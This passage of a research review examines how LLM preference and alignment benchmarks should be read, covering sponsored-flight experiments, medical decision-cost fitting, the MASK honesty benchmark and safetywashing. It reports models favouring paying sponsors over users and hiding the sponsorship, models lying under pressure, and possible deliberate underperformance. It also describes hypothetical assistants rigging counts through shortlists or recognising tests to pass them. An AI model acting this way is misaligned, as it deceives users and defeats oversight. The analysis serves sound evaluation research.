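Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weak effects. Training to be helpful may override a model's preferences, or the preferences may never have worked as goals and may only be loose associations picked up from text. If helpfulness training is the reason, the preferences could still influence behaviour where that training is weaker or the request is more ambiguous.

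### Writing for a better prize

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested effort more directly. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, chose between outcomes such as curing 1,000 terminally ill people from one country or 1,000 from another. The researchers used some of these choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome, and the estimates correctly predicted about 94% of the choices they had set aside for testing.

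The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other models compared pairs of pieces, one for a high-ranked outcome and one for a low-ranked outcome, without seeing which was which. The piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is compatible with no effect.

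This would mean little if nothing could have changed the quality of the writing or if the judges couldn't detect a change. Zhou and Ackerman therefore made other changes to the prompt:

- A model told that the competition was important and that it had to do well beat the ordinary version 76.8% of the time.
- A model described as "world-class" beat one described as "skilled" 61.2% of the time.
- A piece written to benefit a harmful cause beat one with no stated cause only 40.5% of the time.

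The last result shows that models do sometimes respond to what happens if they win, but a larger gap between the two outcomes on a model's own scale made no difference. Letting the models reason before writing the essays didn't help either.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured this way are not desires that motivate the models, so preferences that look misaligned are "not necessarily a safety concern". That is a reasonable conclusion about how much effort models make, but it is too reassuring about the advice they give. An assistant that writes equally good leaflets for all three candidates can still recommend candidate A to everyone who asks. The models may also not have believed that an essay would cure a thousand people, and if so, the lack of an effect on their effort is weaker evidence of what they value.

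### Separating beliefs from priorities

A bad decision can come from a wrong belief or from the wrong priorities. A doctor who sends a sick patient home may have underestimated the risk, or known it and cared too little. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separate beliefs from priorities by asking a model for the probability of illness and then, in a separate question, for a decision. They then look for the weighting of possible outcomes that best explains the model's decisions, given the probabilities it reported.

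In the medical problems, the model can diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of illness is p, the expected penalty is 1 − p for diagnosing it, 4p for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring.

| Probability of illness | Diagnose | Rule out | Defer | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
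| 10% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Rule out |
| 30% | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.50 | Defer |
| 60% | 0.40 | 2.40 | 0.50 | Diagnose |

With these costs, the best choice changes from ruling out to deferring when the probability of illness reaches 12.5%, and from deferring to diagnosing at 50%. An observer who knows only the probabilities and the decisions can infer the relative costs. If the model starts to diagnose at 50%, it must treat deferring as 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If it stops ruling out illness at 12.5%, it must treat a missed illness as 0.5/0.125 = 4 times as bad as a false alarm.

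Real decisions don't change so neatly, so Yamin and colleagues use a standard statistical model of choice in which cheaper actions are only more likely:

P(action) = exp(−expected cost of that action) / sum of exp(−expected cost) over all actions.

At a 10% probability of illness, the costs above imply a 40% chance that the model rules it out. Multiplying all three costs by ten raises that chance to 73%. The overall size of the fitted costs therefore reflects how reliably the model takes the action with the lowest expected cost, and only the ratios between the costs describe its priorities.

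Suppose two models both rule out illness in a patient who has a 30% chance of being ill. When asked separately, the first model puts the chance at 10% and the second at 30%. If the penalty is 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring, ruling out the illness is the right choice at 10%, so the first model may have the right priorities and need only better information. At 30%, ruling it out beats deferring only if the penalty for a miss is less than 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7, so the second model either has different priorities or made a slip. Decisions about more patients would help to tell which. If we had assumed that both models knew the chance was 30%, both would have seemed to care too little about missed illness.

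The method assumes that the model acts on the probability it reports. Yamin and colleagues added random errors that changed the reported probabilities by about 10% on average, and the typical fitted ratios moved by no more than 2.5%. This test doesn't cover a model that systematically understates risks to justify a decision it already favours, and such a model's priorities would seem innocent.

### Stated costs and fitted costs

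Yamin and colleagues applied the method to heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The table shows the percentage of decisions that match the best action under three sets of costs: those the model stated when asked, those fitted to its ordinary decisions, and those fitted to its decisions when the prompt included the true probability.

| Model | Stated | Fitted | Fitted, probability given |
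|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24 | 82 | 90 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58 | 75 | 99 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41 | 73 | 99 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55 | 61 | 91 |

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's stated costs predicted its decisions less accurately than picking one of the three actions at random, which would be right a third of the time. The fitted costs have an advantage because they are estimated from the decisions they are supposed to explain. A high match can also be easy to achieve when models nearly always defer, as they did in some settings. A deferral cost close to zero explains this behavior perfectly without showing how the model weighs false alarms against missed illnesses.

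The researchers also told the models which costs to use, as a hospital might, and fitted new costs to the resulting decisions. The fitted cost ratios usually moved toward the target, but some fell short or overshot, and a minority moved away from it. GPT-5 with high reasoning most often ended up near the target, while DeepSeek R1 most often moved the wrong way. The benefit of these instructions correlated at 0.56 with the benefit expected if models had adopted the stated costs, and at 0.91 with the benefit expected from the costs they actually adopted. Much of the shortfall therefore arose because models only partly adopted the stated costs. This could be a failure of competence as well as disposition, since applying the costs takes some arithmetic.

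Giving the models the true probability changed their priorities as well as their beliefs, though it should have corrected only their beliefs. The models became more decisive, as if they now assigned a higher cost to deferring. The fitted costs describe how a model decides with a particular prompt, and they may differ with another prompt even if it only adds a fact.

### When someone else pays

If a model knows what a user wants and still recommends something else, the reason is more likely to be its disposition. The closest tests to this give a model a reason to favour someone other than the user. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models, the newest from late 2025, work as assistants on a travel site. In standing instructions, the site's operator encouraged but didn't require them to favour airlines that paid it a commission. A user then asked for a flight, and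 the assistant had two similar options, a cheap one and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, Qwen3 Next 70%, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Comparing two prices takes almost no calculation, so a lack of competence is a poor explanation. However, the user never stated a ranking, so the models had to infer from the prices that she would prefer the cheaper flight. The assistant also had two principals, one of whom had encouraged it to recommend the sponsored flight.

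In a second experiment, the user explicitly asked to book with a particular airline, which wasn't a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned a sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of cases, depending on the user's apparent wealth and the amount of reasoning. Mentioning an alternative departs from her wishes much less than booking it would. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and left out the flight's price 21% of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights themselves.

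These tendencies don't always occur together. Claude 4.5 Opus had one of the lowest rates of recommending the sponsored flight in the first experiment and almost never described it more favourably in the second, yet when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it concealed the sponsorship about 98% of the time. A ranking of the models by "loyalty to the user" would therefore depend heavily on how these behaviours were weighted.

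The models seemed to be following an instruction to promote certain airlines more than pursuing the operator's profits. In a version of the test that stated the user's wealth and the commission rate, most models adjusted their recommendations to the user's wealth, but raising the commission from 1% to as much as 20% had a less consistent effect. Some models already recommended the sponsored flight so often that there was little room for an increase.

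Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. In another experiment, an operator told the assistant to promote payday lenders, and a user described serious money problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the lenders in all 200 conversations. The researchers counted promotions with a keyword search, which would also include warnings against such loans, but a check of 30 replies suggested that these were rare.

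Small errors in marking nearly reversed some of the results. In one early version, the marking model ran out of space before giving a verdict, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, when the original study suggested about 65%. In another, the marking model's input included the assistant's private reasoning, and it treated the word "sponsoring" there as evidence that the user knew about the sponsorship. This produced a concealment rate of 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study.

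Models can have favourites even without a sponsor. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports experiments in which well-known brands dominated recommendations when the products were otherwise identical, but this dominance disappeared as soon as the products differed in quality. A slight liking for the red pot likewise shows only when the two pots hold nearly the same amount. Sponsorship had a much stronger effect in the flight experiments, where it often outweighed a price difference of several hundred dollars.

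An operator can also influence the result before the user has stated her preferences. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses a simulated shopping assistant to study a platform that asks only about features on which the sponsored product does well. Suppose the sponsored flat has a balcony but is on a busy street. The assistant asks the flat-hunter whether she wants a balcony, she truthfully says yes, and it recommends the flat. The recommendation fits everything she said, but she may care far more about a quiet street. A test that checks only whether the choice fits the stated preferences would give this assistant full marks.

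### Stable tendencies and passing effects

Nobody in these experiments received a donation, missed a diagnosis or bought a ticket. Most tasks ended after a single reply, whereas a real travel assistant might exchange many messages with a user who can object or shop elsewhere. A model that classifies the situation as artificial may also give the stakes less weight.

Deciding whether a result reflects a lasting tendency or only the prompt is harder still, because every reply depends partly on the prompt. A stable disposition should survive changes that don't affect anyone's interests, but it can reasonably respond to changes that do. Wu and colleagues reworded the sponsorship instruction twice and found no significant difference in the average rate. This is some evidence of stability, though an average over many models could also stay the same if some models' rates rose and others' fell.

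In the study by Maier and colleagues, when the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models. The models evidently could avoid favouring the sponsor. The table may have helped by putting the prices side by side before the recommendation, or the models may have taken the word "neutral" as a sign of what kind of advice the user wanted. Some replies may also have stopped at the table without recommending anything. Whatever the reason, 46.9% isn't a fixed measure of how far the open-weight models favour a sponsor over a user.

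Direct instructions sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it far more often in nearly all conditions, whether the prompt put the customer first, put the company first or weighed both equally. Loyalty to either the customer or the company doesn't explain this well.

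Agents that operate websites are influenced by the design of the page as well as the prompt. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models on pages with design features meant to influence human choices and found that the models were highly susceptible to them. More reasoning changed which features worked but didn't remove the effect. An agent's choice of hotel may therefore show more about the design of the booking page than about the agent.

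To test more closely whether an assistant knows a preference but doesn't act on it, researchers could give it a user's complete ranking of five flights, with a sponsored flight below her first choice, and ask it to recommend one. They would also ask which flight she likes best in a separate conversation that doesn't mention a sponsor. If the assistant answers that question correctly but recommends the sponsored flight when an operator is paying, it probably didn't misread her ranking. Moving the sponsored flight from second place to last would also show how much worse an option for the user the assistant will recommend.

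## Which alignment claims the scores support and which failures they miss

Naming a user's favourite flight shows less about an assistant than recommending it while another airline is paying. People who cite a test score as evidence of alignment may have claims of very different strength in mind. For the club's assistant, they run roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. The members can't trust it to count ballots.
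2. It can count ballots.
3. It will count them correctly when a member asks.
4. It will do so even if nobody asks, or if somebody would gain from a wrong result.
5. It has the right preferences, so it wants the members to get the winner that their ballots and rules produce.

A low score is good evidence that the members can't trust the assistant with the count, as long as the assistant was trying and the format was fair. GPT-5.2 never declared a problem impossible until the prompt allowed an empty answer, so its earlier failures are weak evidence about whether it could prove impossibility. Banning tools can also hide an ability.

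A high score supports the claim that the assistant can count in elections of the size and kind tested, provided no shortcut would have earned the same score. Even then, an assistant that is right in 95% of elections has only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of getting twenty in a row right.

Benchmark prompts include an instruction to count the ballots, so the scores are direct evidence about requests worded that way. Club members are seldom that explicit. One of them might forward forty messages and add, "Can you sort out where we're having the dinner?" The assistant has to notice that the messages contain rankings, that two people changed their minds and that the club's rules prescribe a method for counting. Researchers could put the same ballots in such a thread and compare the results with those for the original prompts.

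If the secretary only wants help tidying up minutes that name A as the winner but include nine ballots that elect C, an assistant that scores 95% on counting may correct the commas and leave the wrong winner in place. A plain counting task also can't show whether the assistant would resist a competing interest. Testing that requires comparing the same task with and without the interest, as in the proposed test with five flights.

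No single experiment can establish that an assistant has the right preferences. It might pass every test because it follows instructions well, or because nothing it favours was at stake. A claim about its preferences also covers untested situations, so the evidence has to come from its conduct in many situations with different things at stake. Someone also has to define "right", which a program that checks counts can't do. An assistant can have the right preferences and still make honest mistakes in counting.

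### What a score of 95% leaves open

Suppose the members believe, before any test, that nine in ten assistants like theirs are faithful and one in ten would rig an election for A if it could. Bayes' rule gives the odds after the test:

odds after = odds before × P(score of 95% | faithful) / P(score of 95% | unfaithful)

If a faithful and an unfaithful assistant would each score 95%, the result is equally probable for both, and the ratio of the two probabilities is 1. The odds that the assistant is faithful therefore stay at 9 to 1 after the test, and a longer test of the same kind wouldn't change them.

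The test result is still partly bad news for the members, because it raises the chance that their assistant is a capable cheat. Suppose half of all such assistants, faithful or not, can count well enough to rig an election. Before the test, the chance that their assistant was a capable cheat was 5%. Now that the members know it can count, the chance is 10%.

A test can shift the odds that an assistant is faithful only if it includes questions that faithful and unfaithful assistants would answer differently. For example, each question could give the assistant a reason to want A to win while the ballots elect someone else. If a faithful assistant gets 95% of these right and an unfaithful one gets 60%, each correct answer multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58. Ten correct answers in a row multiply the odds by about 99, raising them from 9 to 1 to roughly 890 to 1. But if the unfaithful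 assistant recognises the test and answers as a faithful one would, the ratio is 1 again and the odds don't change.

### Failures that earn full marks

If the three apprentices ask an assistant for a stable matching and it returns the one that favors the tradespeople, it has served the wrong principal. A program that checks only for blocking pairs will still give it full marks.

A better preference test could catch this. The prompt would name the client, and the program would accept only the stable matching that is best for the client's side. The researchers would then change the client but keep the rankings, and a faithful assistant would change its answer accordingly.

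An assistant can also pick the voting rule that elects its favourite, such as plurality for A in the nine-ballot election. A single recommendation of plurality doesn't prove bias, because many people like the rule. Researchers could test for bias by swapping the names A and C on all nine ballots and asking again. Plurality now elects C, and instant-runoff, which elected C before, elects A. An assistant that chooses rules on their merits would recommend plurality both times, while one that favours A would switch to instant-runoff. The test also has to give the assistant a reason to favour A, such as an operator who would gain from A's win, or the bias may not appear.

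An assistant can cheat just as effectively by controlling the list of options. Suppose the club votes by plurality and the assistant favours C. It leaves B off the ballot, perhaps on the grounds that B is too similar to the others. The two voters who would have put B first now vote for C, and C beats A by 5 to 4 even if the assistant counts the votes honestly. A test could ask for a shortlist of five from forty options, once with a reason to favour one of them and once without. This is harder to mark because many shortlists are reasonable, so the evidence would have to be statistical, such as how often the assistant omits an option when doing so helps the one it favours.

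Finally, an assistant can count correctly and then announce a different winner. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for detecting this kind of dishonesty. It defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes and is meant to make somebody else believe it. Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact. One prompt pressures the model to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. Neutral questions in separate conversations establish what the model says when it has no reason to lie. Another model extracts the answers, and a program compares them. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief, and a false answer that it gives consistently counts as an error instead of a lie.

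*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six types of pressure in the MASK benchmark. In one type, the model privately receives specific facts and is encouraged to tell the user something false. An assistant that holds an election's ballots is in a similar position. MASK asks no neutral questions for this type because the facts are in the prompt. An election test would still need neutral questions, since the prompt contains the ballots but not the winner.

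Researchers could mistake counting errors for lies, though. If an assistant gets a close election right 90% of the time, two independent honest counts will disagree in at least 18% of cases. Researchers would therefore need a control that compares pairs of neutral counts. They could also check whether the wrong results keep favouring A.

MASK covers only explicit falsehoods. The announcement "A received the most first-place votes" would pass because it is true, even though it leaves out that C won.

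A model could also do badly on purpose, which would make an ability look absent, and marking its answers can't reliably expose this.

### When alignment means agreement

Some researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a model's choices agree with a given set of preferences. In *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*, Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025) used the word this way for a car's voice assistant that reminds the driver what to bring. They wrote down an imaginary user's preferences over 40 objects in 23 situations, such as a trip to a park in the rain. The models were GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, all from 2023.

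They define two grades of alignment. A model is partially aligned if it ranks x above y whenever the user does. It is fully aligned if it also treats two objects as tied whenever the user does. One measure is the share of the user's strict preferences that the model also holds. The other is a distance,

K = D + p·W,

where D is the number of pairs that the model ranks the opposite way round from the user, and W is the number of pairs that one of them ranks and the other ties. They set the penalty p at 0.5.

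In their example, a user wants protection from rain. She ranks a raincoat and an umbrella first, then a jacket, then a laptop and keys. Two agents order the objects differently, and applying the measures to them gives:

| | Order | Strict preferences shared | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | raincoat = umbrella > jacket > laptop = keys | | |
| Agent 1 | raincoat = umbrella > jacket = laptop = keys | 6 of 8 | 1 |
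| Agent 2 | raincoat > umbrella > jacket > laptop > keys | 8 of 8 | 1 |

Agent 2 has a perfect score for partial alignment, although it will always push the raincoat on someone who doesn't mind which she takes. The two agents are equally good on the distance measure.

The measures conflicted much more in the experiments. Karnysheva and colleagues asked the models about pairs of objects, in both orders, and turned the answers into a ranking in two ways. One method gives an object a point for each object it beats and half a point for each tie. GPT-4 shared 85% of the user's strict preferences under this method. The other method ties all the objects in any circle of answers, such as umbrella over jacket, jacket over keys and keys over umbrella. Under this method GPT-4 shared only 14% of the strict preferences, but its distance from the user improved, falling from 241.5 to 170.7.

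The second method did well on distance partly because it produced so many ties. For Llama 2, it put the 40 objects into an average of 1.04 groups, so in nearly every situation it treated an umbrella and a laptop as equally useful. Its distance was 176.9, close to the study's best result of 167.4. Distance is the measure of full alignment, so a car assistant can score near the top on it with almost no preference about what to take out in the rain.

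Even a perfect score on both measures would show only that the model knows what this user would want, because the models had no reason to recommend anything else, such as a shop paying them for every raincoat sold. Karnysheva and colleagues warn developers not to take the results as evidence of alignment beyond what they tested, and add that agreement with preferences does not measure bias or toxicity.

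### Safety scores that track general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how far benchmarks with "safety" or "alignment" in their descriptions measure anything beyond general ability. The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, put the tests on a common scale, and found the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. They used this combination, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, as a general ability score. They then correlated it with the models' scores on each safety benchmark, where higher always meant safer.

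| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations in everyday situations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as graded by a language model | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers people prefer | 62% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −50% |
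| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −67% |

For comparison, the ordinary ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. So MT-Bench, a standard measure of alignment with human preferences, measured general ability about as well as those tests did. A company could train a larger model and advertise its higher "alignment" score as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

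They also noticed a possible difference between ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, and MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test, which measure what models tend to do. More capable models did worse on the last two. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring. For example, two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy look interchangeable, but one correlated with accuracy at 95.5% and the other at 20.1%.

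These models are now old, and they ranged from very small to fairly large, which tends to raise such correlations. A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, because the members of the club need someone who can count, whatever else a counting test correlates with. But the correlation means that a better score doesn't show that developers did anything specifically for safety.

Nobody seems to have published this correlation for preference-reasoning benchmarks. It would probably be high for answerable questions, which resemble ordinary logic tests, but it could be low or even negative for unanswerable ones. In the partial-order test with the most statements, the models that did best on answerable questions did worst on unanswerable ones, and training for reasoning has made other models abstain less. A single correlation for the whole benchmark could hide this difference, so researchers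 should report one for each kind of question.

### Measuring tendencies separately

MASK, published a year later by an overlapping group of researchers, supports the distinction between knowledge and conduct. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 87.3%) but to be less honest under pressure (a correlation of −59.9%). Ren and colleagues list lying rates for ten models, ranging from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2, both from before the spring of 2025.

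The club's odds stay at 9 to 1 only if skilled assistants are faithful as often as unskilled ones. If they are faithful less often, a high score on counting is weak evidence that the assistant is unfaithful. The MASK figures are too limited to justify changing the odds much, because the models come from only a few developers, whose training methods differ in ways other than scale. *PropensityBench* (2025), a later study that measures unsafe tendencies in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, also found a different relationship, with a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general ability. A buyer could not have identified the well-behaved models by their general ability in either study.

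Developers have also started to report competence and disposition separately. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) has a section on propensities with one assessment, which tests whether the model makes statements that contradict its own knowledge. The report calls this an initial step.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether measuring a model's tendencies helps predict which questions it will get right. One tendency was ultracrepidarianism, the habit of answering questions without knowing enough to answer them. They measured it on easy questions, then tried to predict which of 360 other questions each model would get right, half of which had no answer in the text provided. A prediction program given only the abilities each question required scored 0.673 for accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the tendency raised the score to 0.689. On six existing benchmarks,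 adding measured tendencies made no detectable difference when the program was trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, but it raised the score by 0.019 when the program was tested on a benchmark left out of its training.

These gains are small, but they were measured by whether the answer was correct, which depends mostly on ability. The researchers expect tendencies to matter more in long tasks and in dealings with other people. They found a larger effect when they wrote instructions that pushed the models towards one extreme or the other, in seven steps. For most combinations of model and tendency, the measured tendency followed the instructions closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more. A claim that a model is cautious therefore holds for a particular set of instructions, which an operator can change.

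*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, by much of the same team, extends the approach to 28 tendencies, including risk aversion, altruism, competitiveness and the need for power. It supplies 8,376 questions written by one language model. For each question, a second model judged how strong or weak the tendency could be in somebody who still answered correctly. The range it gave matched the intended one exactly for 30.5% of questions and came within one step at both ends for 83.2%. The questions use six ranges equally often, so a judge that always gave the same well-chosen range would be exactly right 17% of the time and within one step 50% of the time. The questions are therefore better than arbitrary but still rough. The team hasn't yet reported how any AI system scores on them.

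Loyalty to a principal is not among the 28 entries. The closest ones, such as agreeableness, conformity and benevolence, don't distinguish a client from a stranger, so an agreeable assistant might give in to whoever wrote to it last.

### Is a miscount an alignment failure?

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defines an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what she wants. By this definition, an assistant that buys apples because it thinks she likes them is aligned even if she prefers oranges. Better knowledge of her preferences would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Christiano concedes that broader definitions are defensible, but thinks they include problems that are much less urgent and probably need quite different techniques. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he called the narrower property "intent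 alignment".

On this view, a score for preference reasoning measures how useful an aligned assistant would be, or how dangerous a misaligned one would be. Questions without an answer are a partial exception, because Christiano expects an aligned assistant to try to judge whether to ask about the apples, given how much the choice matters to her, how sure it is and how annoying the question would be. A model that fills in her preferences without asking may have made that judgement badly or never made it, and only the second would be misalignment.

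Hosseini and colleagues disagree, calling preference reasoning fundamental to alignment. Their case is strongest from the user's point of view. An assistant that is willing to follow a user's preferences but misreads them still acts against them, and its good intentions don't help the diner who gets the wrong meal.

Hosseini and colleagues used the term "intention-action misalignment" for cases where a model seemed to aim for one standard and then chose an outcome that violated it. If that standard was what the user wanted, Christiano would call the model aligned but mistaken.

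This is partly a dispute about the word "alignment", but it affects what researchers work on. Khanna counts miscalculation as misalignment, but he proposes training that explicitly rewards fair outcomes to improve a model's sense of fairness, and harder benchmarks with ties and missing preferences to improve its procedures. These separate remedies fit Christiano's claim that the two problems need different techniques. Khanna's broader usage also, awkwardly, makes a simple vote-counting program more aligned than an honest assistant that sometimes makes mistakes. And it invites the confusion that *Safetywashing* describes, because it counts any gain in arithmetic as a gain in alignment.

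A third view is that nobody can cleanly separate trying from succeeding in a language model. The same training shapes both, and observers have to infer what a model is trying to do from outputs that also depend on its ability. Christiano concedes some of this, saying that it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system, and that talk of alignment may lose its meaning when an assistant is too weak to recognise the person it serves. For example, models that compare two bundles of dishes by the best item alone would give the same answers whether they were trying to please the diner with a crude idea of what she wants or following a habit that has nothing to do with her.

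Researchers who try to measure tendencies have the same difficulty. When Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instructed Llama 3.2 to answer questions beyond its knowledge, its measured tendency stayed cautious. They couldn't tell whether the model was resisting the instruction or was unable to follow it.

That objection is serious when inferring an aim from a single score, but less convincing against experiments that compare conditions. Allowing GPT-5.2 to return an empty answer showed that it could prove some problems impossible and had held back before. A similar comparison might settle the question about Llama 3.2. Researchers could ask it the same questions but have it write the reply of an overconfident expert in a short story. If it writes the reply easily, it has the ability, and its caution when answering for itself looks like a tendency. If it can't, the original result shows little about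 its disposition.
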